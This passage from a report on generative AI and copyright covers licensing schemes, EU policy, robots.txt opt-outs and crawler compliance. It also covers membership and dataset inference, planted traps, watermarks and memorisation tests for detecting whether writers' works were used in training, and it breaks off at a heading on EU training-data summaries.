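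If the licence also covers the output, generated text or music could compete directly with the originals, which makes a conflict more likely. Without that cover, however, a developer remains liable when its model reproduces a training text word for word. Technical measures reduce this risk but don't eliminate it, so the developer may need further licences even after paying the compulsory royalty.

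At the third step, fair payment can prevent unreasonable prejudice to authors. Martin Senftleben, a copyright scholar at the University of Amsterdam, has argued that even a broad exception can pass if compensation is adequate and authors can still opt out. Wolters Kluwer warns that a compulsory licence could be disproportionate however much authors are paid, because they could not opt out even of uses they found objectionable. An extended licence is easier to defend here if owners can opt out easily and developers can act on their opt-outs.

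The article concludes that a compulsory licence narrow enough to pass the test would probably be too narrow to give developers legal certainty. India's registration requirement raises a separate problem, because the convention does not let countries make foreign authors' rights depend on formalities. India might answer that registration affects only the payment of royalties, but its scheme would leave authors with no right except the royalty.

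### The dispute over compulsion

Supporters of compulsory licences argue that voluntary markets leave out too many people and works. Small creators, for example, often lack the time or knowledge to join a scheme. A study for the European Parliament (2025) found that a compulsory licence with a royalty set by a regulator "appears optimal" under most of its economic assumptions. Such a licence would give developers wide access to works while paying creators enough to keep producing new ones. The study found that AI companies would pass most of the royalties on to consumers, so setting the rate too high would harm the public as well as developers. According to Wolters Kluwer's *European Parliament Study Recommends Statutory Licensing as the Optimal Copyright Framework*, the study acknowledged that the scheme needs an independent rate-setter and cheap administration.

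Members of the European Parliament did not follow the study. On 10 March 2026 they adopted a resolution by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*, 2026). In the resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (European Parliament, 2026), they insisted that owners must remain free to decide whether to license their works for AI and at what price. They opposed letting developers buy a global training licence for a flat-rate payment, but asked the European Commission to look for a way to pay owners for past use.

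They were more open to collective management for the press. For uses beyond training, such as retrieval, they suggested the law could presume that a society manages the rights of publishers and journalists, who would still be free to license individually. This would resemble an extended licence, since the society would act for people who had not joined it.

The European Commission has not committed to an extended or compulsory licence. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026), it promised to explore whether new measures are needed to help owners and developers agree on licences. It is also reviewing the 2019 directive, including the text and data mining exception.

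Opponents of compulsory licences argue that creators would be paid but could no longer refuse. Creators would also lose bargaining power, because a developer that already has permission has no reason to offer more than the official rate. The loss is greatest for novelists and others who still own their copyright. Screenwriters whose studios own their scripts already cannot refuse, and they might gain if the law reserved part of the royalty for writers and did not let them sign it away.

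CEPA's *EU Copyright Needs Reform to Spur Fair AI*, written by a legal scholar for a policy research centre, proposes replacing the opt-out with a right to payment. European authors who never used their opt-out, or whose opt-out developers ignored, would gain from this, while those who had successfully kept their work out of training would lose.

Some scholars would leave training free and charge for the output instead. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, looked for a way to remove copyright obstacles to training while paying authors. He has warned that charging developers before they have a product may hold back innovation. One proposal for journalism is a levy on AI systems that can replace human reporting. Collecting societies would receive the money and spend it on journalists, including through social and cultural funds.

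A levy on output would apply to companies that trained their models abroad, and a start-up would owe nothing until it offered a service. Collecting societies would not have to trace every work in a dataset, because the amount due would depend on the service. But creators would have no say over what went into the dataset, and developers would have less reason to keep a record of it.

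## Opt-outs, crawler blocking and why excluded works still get in

A creator who wants to keep a work out of training has to express the refusal where a developer's software will find it, and the developer then has to act on it. The most familiar method is robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that tells crawlers which pages they may fetch. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, dates the practice to 1994, when site owners had search engines in mind. The file below asks OpenAI to keep its training crawler, GPTBot, off the whole site, but lets in the crawler that OpenAI uses for search:

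```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The asterisk stands for every crawler that the file does not name. A named crawler follows only the rules under its name, so OpenAI's search crawler is allowed to fetch the drafts, though the site's owner may not have intended this.

A crawler can ignore robots.txt and load a page anyway. According to the internet standard for robots.txt, its rules "are not a form of access authorization" (quoted in Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). An owner who wants to enforce a refusal can have the web server, or a network company such as Cloudflare, block the crawler.

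Owners can also ban scraping in a site's terms of use, which people can read easily but older crawlers cannot, or add an opt-out tag to the metadata of an image, PDF or e-book. Really Simple Licensing, a standard that web publishers and technology companies launched in September 2025, also lets owners state a price. A line in robots.txt points to a file of terms, such as free use with credit, a fee for each crawl, or a fee each time a model uses the page in an answer. An associated body, the RSL Collective, offers to negotiate for publishers jointly, much as ASCAP does for songwriters. Developers that don't want to pay can still ignore the file unless the law or a network block deters them.

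### Signals on a website and signals on a work

Robots.txt and site terms cover only the website that sets them. A novelist can use them to protect chapters on a personal website, but not copies elsewhere. Neither a screenwriter nor the Writers Guild can edit the robots.txt file of a fan site or subtitle archive that hosts the dialogue. The guild needs a signal attached to the work itself, so that the refusal applies wherever somebody posts the script.

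An opt-out tag in a PDF's metadata survives when someone uploads the same PDF to another site, but it disappears when someone pastes the text into a web page. A transcript that a fan typed while watching an episode never had a tag.

A registry could cover those copies too. Owners would list their works, and developers would search their datasets for them before training. Wolters Kluwer notes that the European Parliament's March 2026 resolution called on the EU's intellectual property office to manage opt-outs. Collecting societies could supply much of the list, since they already know which works they represent. In Denmark, the songwriters' society Koda and the publishers' association have recommended that their members opt out, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Studios own most television scripts, however, so they would have to list them. A guild could bargain for a promise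 that studios will do so.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is working on signals of both types. The charter of its working group, *AI Preferences (aipref)*, allows a preference to be included in a file's metadata or in the protocol that delivers the file. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) has two labels in its August 2026 draft. An owner who wrote `train-ai=n, search=y` would refuse training and allow search.

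The draft defines "training" as using a work to change the learned parameters of a model that generates content. It limits "search" to services that direct people to the original, and excludes summaries. A news publisher therefore could not use either label to object specifically to retrieval.

When two signals conflict, the draft's default is to follow the more restrictive one. This would help the owner of a script that is tagged against training but posted on a fan site that allows it, provided the developer reads both signals. But Keller and Thomson expect a contract to override a signal, so a studio that tagged a script could still sell a developer permission to train on it.

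Progress has been slow. In September 2025 the IETF moved the group's deadline from August 2025 to August 2026. By March 2026 the group had removed many contentious terms from the vocabulary, according to the IETF's minutes, but the August draft still warned that it did not reflect consensus. Even if the standard is finished, each developer will decide whether to comply.

### How many sites restrict AI crawlers

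In *Consent in Crisis* (2024), Longpre and colleagues audited 14,000 web domains behind widely used training datasets. In April 2023, almost no robots.txt files restricted AI crawlers. A year later, the restrictions covered more than 5% of the tokens in those datasets and more than a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains, according to the summary in *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a protocol for consent and payment. Longpre and colleagues also found that site terms restricted crawling for 45% of C4, one of the datasets.

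More recent counts depend heavily on which sites researchers examine. Mehri and colleagues read the robots.txt files of 569 young business-software and finance companies on 7 October 2026. They found that 18 (3.2%) blocked a training crawler, three blocked an AI search crawler, and 467 named no AI crawler. These companies want people to find them and have little writing to sell, so they are a poor guide to publishers. The researchers also run a company that measures how visible businesses are in AI answers. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), a marketing blog's reading of Cloudflare data, says that 546 of 4,261 files scanned on 5 October (about 13%) disallowed GPTBot. According to Mehri and colleagues, *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that reputable news sites restricted AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites did.

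### How many crawlers comply

Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, tested whether crawlers complied with robots.txt on one busy website that their institution controlled. They put up four versions of the file for two weeks each. The first was the site's usual file, the second asked crawlers to wait 30 seconds between pages, the third closed all but one part of the site to most of them, and the last closed everything. Under the last version, a compliant crawler would request only the robots.txt file, so the researchers measured the share of requests that went to that file.

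Across all types of crawler, average compliance fell from 62% with the delay to 26% with the full ban. Among crawlers that collect AI training data, it instead rose from 56% with the delay to 77% with the full ban, though it was 35% with the partial ban. Compliance with the full ban was 35% for AI search crawlers and 1% for automated browsers that do not identify themselves as a known crawler. GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot were among those that made notable efforts to comply. The experiment covered a single site, and 15 of the 47 crawlers in the full-ban test never checked robots.txt.

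TollBit publishes the largest running count of AI bot requests that bypass robots.txt. It sells bot monitoring and content licensing to publishers, so it gains if they think robots.txt has failed. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) put the share of AI bot requests that bypassed robots.txt at 3.3% in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday reported that the share had risen to 30% by the last quarter of 2025.

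The rise does not show that training crawlers ignore robots.txt more often, because TollBit counts every request to a forbidden page, including those from "page fetchers", which load a page when a chatbot's user asks about it. Under OpenAI's documentation, these requests may ignore robots.txt because a person started them. Perplexity takes the same position, while Anthropic promises that all three of its bots will comply. PPC Land (2026) reports that about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached forbidden pages on European sites in the first half of 2026. That figure counts bots instead of requests, so it cannot be compared with the earlier 30%. Site owners can also record violations only by bots that their robots.txt files restrict, which makes obscure bots appear compliant.

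For a union or guild, these results suggest that the best-known developers' training crawlers mostly respect a clear refusal, while scrapers that hide their identity do not. A developer may also buy text that someone else collected. TollBit (2026) keeps an index of scraping vendors and notes that many do not follow robots.txt by default.

### What counts as a valid opt-out in Europe

A developer that ignores a valid opt-out in the EU risks a copyright claim and a fine under the AI Act. The fine can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (*Kneschke vs. LAION*, Kluwer Copyright Blog). The EU's copyright directive expects opt-outs for online content to be machine-readable, and courts disagree about whether an opt-out written in ordinary prose qualifies. If it did, the bans in websites' terms would exclude far more text than robots.txt does.

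In the leading German case, *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.*, a photographer sued LAION, a non-profit research association that had downloaded his pictures in 2021. LAION was building a dataset of images with descriptions, and it used the copies to check whether each description matched its image. The agency site that hosted the photographs banned automated scraping in its terms. In 2024 a Hamburg court suggested that this plain-language ban could count as machine-readable, since language models can interpret ordinary text. The appeal court disagreed in December 2025. It held that software must be able to interpret such a ban and automatically leave the work out, and that the photographer had not shown that software could do this with prose in 2021.

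The appeal court tied its test to the technology available at the time of copying. According to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *LAION Round 2*, a court would therefore probably not reach the same conclusion about a download in 2025, when language models could read such terms. The same website opt-out might thus be valid against a new dataset but not an older one. The case is now before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

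In late 2024, in a dispute between the publisher DPG Media and HowardsHome, the Amsterdam District Court required no particular technical standard for a reservation of rights, but an automated system had to be able to detect and process it. In Hungary, a news publisher sued a search engine for scraping and indexing its site. The appeal court treated robots.txt as a machine-readable way to object, but ruled in December 2024 that the publisher had not objected because its file allowed all search robots. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Third European Court Decision on the General Purpose TDM Exception Is Out* criticised the court for treating search indexing and text mining as the same activity.

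In *BoligPortal A/S v. ReData A/S*, a Danish court accepted a ban in a website's data policy in October 2025, but the Eastern High Court held in May 2026 that the policy was not machine-readable. A further appeal is pending. Until higher courts settle the question, an owner is safest using robots.txt, plain-language terms and file metadata together. None of these rulings establishes how a screenwriter can opt out when a copy of their work is on someone else's site.

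### How excluded works still get in

Excluded works get in most directly through copies that other people host. The Los Angeles Times (2024) noted an *Atlantic* report that subtitles from thousands of films and television episodes were in a training dataset used by companies including Meta and Anthropic. A studio could therefore block every crawler from its own website and still have its dialogue end up in training data. If twenty sites hold copies, and each independently has a 90% chance of blocking a given crawler, the chance that all twenty block it is only about 12%. One accessible copy is enough, because developers usually delete duplicates anyway.

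Opt-outs and crawler blocking cannot stop a developer from getting books from a pirate library. Authors cannot put a robots.txt file on Library Genesis, and a developer that downloads books there, as Meta did, never visits the author's or publisher's site. The EU's text and data mining exception requires lawful access, so an author may have a claim even without opting out, but must first find out that the developer used the book.

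Reviews, recaps and encyclopaedia entries put parts of a work on sites that permit crawling. A model can learn a novel's plot, characters and best-known lines from them without being trained on the novel itself. Copyright law generally lets people summarise a plot in their own words and quote short passages, so the novelist usually cannot demand that these pages also be excluded from training.

Datasets collected before a publisher opts out still contain its work. If a magazine blocked Common Crawl's crawler in 2024, the crawler would stop collecting new pages, but developers would still have the copies made in 2022. To honour the opt-out, they would have to check old collections against current opt-out signals, and a page's address may have changed or vanished since it was copied.

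A work can also influence a model indirectly, through synthetic text. A model trained on a novel can produce summaries, imitations and sample dialogue, and another developer may train a new model on that output without using the novel itself. The output usually has no record of which works influenced it, so it cannot be matched against a registry unless it repeats recognisable passages.

### Files that AI models cannot read

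A writer can also try to make a file useless for training, which does not depend on a developer's cooperation. In October 2026 the Writers Guild of America East partnered with Cloak, which alters files so that AI models cannot read them properly. The alteration stays with the file when someone forwards it or posts it on another site, so it suits screenwriters better than robots.txt does. If a developer notices the alteration and discards the file, the file still stays out of training.

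The protection is most useful for unpublished samples and drafts that writers send out themselves. It does not help with scripts already in datasets, subtitles made from the finished episode, or clean copies that a studio supplies under licence. Writers also have to prepare a protected version of each revision, and recipients may need an unprotected one for software that searches or formats scripts.

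Comparable tools seem to offer only partial protection, which may not last. TechSpot reported that the maker of another tool for shielding text found that 55.8% of protected passages no longer made their original factual claim when scraped, so over two-fifths still did. A determined scraper could recover the real words, and screen readers could read the wrong ones aloud to blind users without a special fix. Researchers have also partly defeated Glaze, a tool that artists use to protect their images against imitation. "These are not future-proof tools," the computer scientist Gautam Kamath told Scientific American. A protected script may stay in circulation for decades, and developers can try to get past its protection with each new model.

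### The cost to search, archives and research

Critics of blocking argue that it makes the web harder to search, preserve and study. Publishers may also lose readers. Researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land. A freelance journalist who needs editors to find past articles may lose more if those articles become hard to find than if they are used for training.

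Owners who block training lose less search visibility if developers use separate crawlers for training and search. OpenAI lets a site refuse GPTBot and stay in ChatGPT's search results, and 15 of the 18 start-ups that blocked training in Mehri and colleagues' sample allowed every AI search crawler. But some crawlers do both jobs. Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare has applied the stricter of a customer's rules to these, so a customer who blocks training also blocks the crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft's Bing unless the customer changes the setting. Cloudflare wants to push those companies to split their crawlers, but until they do, its customers risk disappearing from search.

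Archives and research are hard to separate from training because they often use the same copies. Common Crawl supplies both academics and AI developers, so an owner who blocks its crawler withholds new pages from both. EU law gives research organisations a separate mining exception that owners cannot opt out of, and LAION relied on it successfully in Hamburg. The exception permits copying, but researchers still cannot collect a page if the server blocks the crawler. An owner could allow known archives and universities by name, but developers could then also find the work in any copies those institutions publish.

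## Testing a trained model for members' works

Few developers publish their datasets, so an owner whose work may have reached a developer despite an opt-out usually cannot check the dataset and may have to look for evidence in the trained model. Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Llama and compute the exact probability it assigns to each word of a script. A closed model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, stays on the developer's computers, so outsiders can see only its answers and, at most, some of the word probabilities.

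A model's good summary of a novel is poor evidence that it was trained on the book, since it can learn the plot from other sources. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's summaries of their books. Researchers have therefore looked for statistical traces of the text itself.

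### Membership inference

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether one item, such as a page of a novel, was in a model's training data. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. For a text *x* of *N* tokens, the loss is:

L(x) = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss on the training text, so the tester classifies a text as training data if its loss falls below a chosen threshold. But some text, such as a standard copyright notice, is easy to predict even for a model that has never seen it, so the test can wrongly flag it.

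In *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) tried to solve this with a score called Min-K%, which averages the log probabilities of the k% of tokens that were least probable under the model. They reasoned that a few words in an unfamiliar text usually get very low probabilities, which would be higher if the model had trained on the text. They got the best results with k set to 20.

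Suppose a model that wasn't trained on a ten-token line of dialogue gives eight of the tokens a probability of 50% each and the other two, say the name of a murderer, 1% each. The line's loss is about 1.48 and its Min-K% score is −4.6. If training on the line raised the two rare tokens to 10% each, the loss would fall by less than a third, to 1.02, while the Min-K% score would halve in size, to −2.3.

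To test the score, Shi and colleagues compared 394 older Wikipedia articles about events, which the models had probably been trained on, with 394 articles about events from 2023 onwards, which they could not have been trained on. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that the test ranks a randomly chosen member above a randomly chosen non-member, on which random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect test scores 1. Min-K% averaged 0.72 across five models.

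They also tried it on OpenAI's GPT-3, using books that ChatGPT seemed to have memorised and books first published in 2023, and reached an AUC of 0.88. They then tested 100 copyrighted books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books. In nearly 90% of them, the test flagged more than half of the excerpts as training data. A novelist reading this in 2023 could reasonably have thought that a usable test existed.

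### Why the early results were misleading

In these experiments, the unseen texts were also newer than the training texts. An article about a 2023 election contains names and events that an older model predicts poorly, so a test can separate the two groups by date without detecting whether a text was used in training.

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) removed the difference in dates. The researchers used Pythia, a family of open models. Its training dataset, the Pile, is public and comes with a set of similar texts that the developers held back from training. With these held-back texts, none of the five tests scored above 0.6 on any type of text except computer code. On Wikipedia articles, Min-K% scored 0.517 for the largest model. The score rose to 0.719 when the researchers replaced the held-back articles with ones written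 from August 2023 onwards.

In *LLM Dataset Inference*, Maini, Jia and colleagues (2024) applied Min-K% to two groups of Wikipedia text, one old and one new, neither of which the model had trained on. The test still separated the groups with an AUC of 0.7, and it wrongly labelled the old group as training data.

Duan and colleagues gave two reasons for the poor results. First, developers typically train on a huge dataset about once, so each text leaves little trace. Second, new text overlaps heavily with old text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the held-back Wikipedia articles also appeared in the training data. An unreleased police drama will likewise share many lines with other police dramas.

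Better tests exist, but their accuracy is still limited. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 small language models to test one of the strongest known methods. They trained each model on a random half of a pool of web text so they could compare models trained with and without a given passage. Even with this comparison, which no outsider can make for a commercial model, the AUC stayed below 0.7 under realistic training conditions. It was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters.

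Their results for single passages are more worrying for anyone who wants to make an accusation. Of the 1,000 passages that the test rated most likely to be training data for one model, 287 were not. For many other passages, the test's result could reverse if the researchers changed only the order of the training data.

Detection became easier when Hayes and colleagues trained a model on the same data ten times, and the AUC rose to 0.797. Developers often train on a fine-tuning set several times, so a guild would have a better chance of detecting scripts in the fine-tuning data of a specialised screenwriting tool than in the pretraining data of a general chatbot.

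Researchers keep proposing new scores. One of them, *Gap-K%* (2026), still requires the probabilities that a model assigns to each token, which developers of closed models can withhold.

### Dataset inference

A test that is right only slightly more often than a coin can still be useful if the tester applies it to thousands of works. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, found that such tests work on language models only when the tester pools many documents. Dataset inference does this systematically, and asks whether a developer used a collection as a whole. Maini and colleagues' version has four steps:

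1. The owner supplies suspect works and comparable works that the developer cannot have seen. The tester splits each group into two parts, A and B.
2. The tester runs part A through the model and calculates many weak scores for each text. Maini and colleagues used 52, including the loss, Min-K% and the change in the model's predictions when the tester adds typos or swaps in synonyms.
3. The tester fits a formula that gives more weight to the scores that best separate suspect from unseen texts in part A. The weights have to be set afresh for each type of writing, because no single score works on all of them.
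4. The tester applies the formula to part B, which gives each text one number, and compares the two groups' averages with a t-test. This produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the developer had used neither group.

Splitting the texts stops the formula from learning the quirks of the works it will be tested on. Maini and colleagues tried the method on 20 parts of the Pile, with 1,000 training texts and 1,000 held-back texts from each. The p-value was below 0.1 every time and often below 10⁻³⁰. When they compared held-back texts with other held-back texts, the method produced no false positives. About 100 texts were enough for more than half of the 20 parts.

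A p-value just below 0.1 would be weak grounds for an accusation, since a sound test produces one by chance up to a tenth of the time. The much lower values are more convincing, but they come from a dataset whose creators had set aside a matching group of unseen texts, and no such group exists for most novels or scripts.

The method also requires the model's loss. Maini and colleagues imagined that a trusted third party, such as a law enforcement agency, would get the loss from the developer. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) describes a version that works without it, but excludes cases in which the developer trained on fewer than half of the suspect samples. A guild that submitted every script its members had ever written might therefore miss a developer that had trained on the third of them it found online.

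### Pooling works and drafts through a guild

The number of works a tester needs depends on how far apart the two groups' scores are. Statisticians express this as a standardised difference, *d*, which is the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. The number of works in each group is approximately:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² / d²

The value of z₁ depends on how many false accusations the tester will tolerate, and z₂ on how often the test should succeed when the developer did use the works. For a one-sided error rate of 1%, z₁ is 2.33. For an 80% chance of success (80% power), z₂ is 0.84. If *d* is 0.1, the test needs 2 × 3.17² / 0.01, or about 2,000 works in each group. A difference of 0.1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.53, which is typical of what Duan and colleagues found.

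These 2,000 works are only for the final comparison in part B, so the tester would need more works to set the weights in part A. If the developer used only half of the suspect works, the average difference would fall to 0.05 and the tester would need about 8,000 works for the comparison.

Few authors have written 2,000 separate works. A novelist could cut twenty novels into 2,000 passages, but passages from the same book share characters, vocabulary and style, so their scores tend to move together. If scores within a book had a correlation of 0.05, the 2,000 passages would carry about as much information as 340 independent ones. A guild can instead take one passage from each of thousands of works. It can also share the cost of the test among its members and repeat the test on new models, though it has to adjust for the number of tests, because testing 20 innocent developers at a 1% error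 rate gives an 18% chance of accusing at least one of them.

A guild may also find it easier to assemble the unseen works. Maini and colleagues suggested using unpublished drafts, and screenwriters write plenty of them. The Writers Guild of America West runs a registry where writers deposit scripts, including many unproduced ones, although the guild would need the writers' permission to use them in a test.

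Drafts can be a poor control. A polished final version may be easier to predict than a rough draft, even for a model trained on neither. A draft that shares most of its sentences with the published book also makes the comparison less informative, because a model trained on the book has trained on most of the draft too. Drafts can also become public. A television script, for example, passes through agents, producers and actors, any of whom might leak it to a site that crawlers visit.

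Complete unpublished works by the same writers, from the same years and in the same genres, would avoid some of these problems. But writers and publishers do not choose at random what to release, so unpublished works may differ in quality from published ones. Members could prevent this with a lottery. If 200 poets each wrote twenty poems and drew lots to decide which ten to publish, they would have 2,000 published and 2,000 unpublished poems that differed only by chance. But they would have to keep half of the poems off the market until the test was over.

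### The risk of a false accusation

Zhang and colleagues argue that even careful comparisons like these cannot prove that a developer trained on a work. To know how often a test would wrongly indicate training, the tester has to know how the same model would behave if the developer had left the work out. The only direct way to find out is to retrain the model without the work, and outsiders have neither the data nor the money to do that for a large commercial model. Testers therefore estimate the error rate from other texts, which may differ from the suspect work in ways unrelated to training.

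Zhang and colleagues' main example is about the effect of publication. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random and nearly called him Leo Osborne. The two versions of the first book would then be perfectly matched, one published and one not. But a model that had never trained on the book would still score the Harry Potter version as more familiar, because the web is full of reviews, fan fiction and news about Harry Potter. The test would wrongly indicate that the developer had trained on the book. A lottery among poets would not entirely prevent the same mistake.

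Another possible test compares works published just before a model's training cutoff with works published just after it, so that style and subject barely change between the two groups. However, a developer may have copied a newspaper's site a year before the official cutoff, in which case none of the articles from just before the cutoff would be in the dataset even though thousands of older ones were. Some developers also add newer material after the cutoff, so the model may have been trained on the later articles too.

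A developer could use such errors in its defence. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flagged unused items as training data when they closely resembled training items. They described how an accused company could discredit an investigator by showing a judge how badly the test performed on such items.

The objection is strongest for famous works, which leave traces all over the web. It is weaker for a short story that nobody reviewed or quoted, since publishing it would hardly have changed the rest of the training data. Maini and colleagues' method may therefore be reasonably trustworthy for a large collection of obscure works with well-matched controls. But an opponent would ask how likely the guild was to be wrong, and the guild could not give a firm figure.

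### Planted markers

An owner can solve the control problem by adding something random to a work before publishing it. Suppose a news site picks one code at random from 10,000 possible codes and hides it in its articles. Later, the tester calculates a model's loss on all 10,000 codes and ranks them. If the model never saw the chosen code, there is no reason for it to rank higher than the others, so the chance that it lands in the top 100 is at most 1%. In general, the false-accusation rate is at most:

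k / |X|

Here |X| is the number of possible codes and *k* is the lowest rank that the tester accepts as proof. The limit holds for any model, however the developer trained it. Publication does not distort the result, because nobody reviews or quotes a meaningless code.

Mapmakers once drew fictitious streets to catch rivals who copied their maps. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, tried the same idea on a language model with 1.3 billion parameters. They inserted a different trap sequence of 25, 50 or 100 tokens into each of 7,500 public-domain books, repeating it up to 1,000 times within the book. The books then became part of the model's training set of three trillion tokens. After training, the researchers compared the traps with similar sequences they had generated but left out of the training set.

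| Length of trap | Repeated 10 times | Repeated 100 times | Repeated 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 0.515 | 0.524 | 0.557 |
| 50 tokens | 0.506 | 0.521 | 0.627 |
| 100 tokens | 0.552 | 0.639 | 0.748 |

The figures are AUCs for the best of the three tests. Existing methods scored 0.513 and 0.524 on ordinary books without traps, so the longest and most frequent traps noticeably improved detection. Unpredictable sequences were also easier to detect than natural ones.

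Repeating a trap of 100 nonsense tokens 1,000 times adds 100,000 tokens to a book. The average book in the experiment had about 98,000, so the trap would roughly double its length, which no novelist would accept. The method suits websites better, because a publisher can spread a trap over many articles in text that readers cannot see. Meeus and colleagues confirmed that a common type of web crawler collected such hidden text. However, a trap hidden in a script, like an opt-out tag, is missing from a fan's transcript.

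Developers routinely remove duplicates from training data, which may also delete the traps. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes traps whose copies differ slightly from one another, so that they survive. It acknowledges that a developer who searched for traps might still remove them.

A watermark avoids repetition by spreading the marker through the wording. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and a language model paraphrases the work so that green words appear more often than they would by chance. A model trained on enough of this text tends to use the same green words more often in its own answers, and the tester counts them. According to Zhang and colleagues, this test can detect the training with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. A guild's works might well make up that much of a fine-tuning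 set, but they are very unlikely to make up that much of a large chatbot's pretraining data.

*Watermarking for Proprietary Dataset Protection* (2026) examines whether this kind of test is ready for practical use. Whatever the statistical results, creative writers have an obvious reason to object to software rewording their work. A company may not mind this in its product descriptions, but a poet who lets software choose the words gives up much of the poem.

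*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) describes markers and watermarks as "indisputable" ways to verify the use of data, but also calls for versions that withstand deliberate removal. The description is fair when a test detects a marker. If a test finds nothing, the developer may have left the work out, stripped the marker or trained a model that did not retain it. Markers also cannot verify the use of books and scripts that writers have already published without them.

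### Memorised passages

Sometimes a model memorises a work, meaning that it can reproduce long passages of it. Testing for memorisation needs no control group, because a sentence can continue in so many ways that a model is extremely unlikely to produce fifty particular tokens by accident. Claimants in copyright suits have used reproduced passages as evidence.

In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models for memorisation of 200 books. They moved through each book ten characters at a time and calculated the probability that a model given 50 tokens would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least 0.1%. This is a demanding standard, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only about 0.5%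 of the time.

Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but there were exceptions. Llama 3.1 70B, a large model from Meta, had memorised almost all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and George Orwell's *1984*. For 43% of the Harry Potter book, it would reproduce the exact text at least half the time. The researchers also generated a nearly complete copy of the book. The same model had memorised only about 0.6% of the passages in Books3 as a whole, so a low average across many books does not rule out that a model has memorised almost all of one.

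The researchers checked for false alarms by testing Llama on four books published after its training. No passage came close to the threshold except copyright notices and popular quotations. They also tested Phi 4, a model whose developer did not train it on whole copyrighted books. It reproduced small parts of one book, all of them famous quotations from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. Memorisation is therefore strong evidence that a model trained on a passage, but the passage may have come from a source other than the owner's book.

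Failing to find memorised text is much weaker evidence. Meta trained Llama on Books3, which includes *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta. Yet Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce less than 0.4% of the novel with a probability of 1% or more. If Meta's records had stayed secret, this test would have given Kadrey almost no evidence to show a court. Hayes and colleagues also could not extract any of the 713 training passages that their test had correctly identified, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts.

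Exact matching also misses near copies. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. Larger models generally showed more memorisation of both kinds.

Memorisation can be detected in closed models too. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports tests of fourteen books on four commercial models. The researchers recovered two whole books almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2025. These were again *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and *1984*. The researchers called their results a loose lower bound, partly because they made only one attempt per book in most experiments. Commercial systems change, so another tester may be unable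 to repeat a result.

### What the tests can prove about a closed model

The table sets out what a guild could learn about a closed model from each test.

| Test | Information needed from the model | What a positive result can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference on one work | Token probabilities | Nothing reliable about that work |
| Dataset inference | Token probabilities, or only text in the black-box version | That the model responds differently to the suspect works, and that the developer used some of them if the controls are valid |
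| Random marker | Token probabilities | That marked text was in the training data, with a known limit on the error rate |
| Watermark | Text | That watermarked text was in the training data, with a known error rate |
| Memorised passages | Text | That the passage was in the training data, from the owner's copy or another one |

Without the developer's help, a guild can therefore rely mainly on watermarks and memorised passages. Watermarks suit few creative works, and memorised passages favour famous authors such as Rowling and Orwell. Dataset inference is the most promising method for ordinary members, whose scripts or stories are a small part of a dataset, but its result would better justify demanding access to the developer's records than making a final accusation.

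None of the tests can show whether a developer bought a work, scraped it or downloaded it from a pirate site. A marker could help if the owner put a different one in each copy. For example, a studio that hid one code in the scripts on its awards site and another in the scripts it licensed could tell which set a developer had used. The tests also do not measure how much a work contributed to a particular answer, which a collecting society would need to know to base royalties on influence.

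## Disclosure duties, audits and lawsuits

Creators could resolve most of the questions that tests on a finished model leave open if they could see the developer's own records. The EU and California now require developers to publish some information about their training data, but neither requires a list of individual works. Creators have so far learned much more from lawsuits than from these disclosures.

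### The EU's training-data summaries

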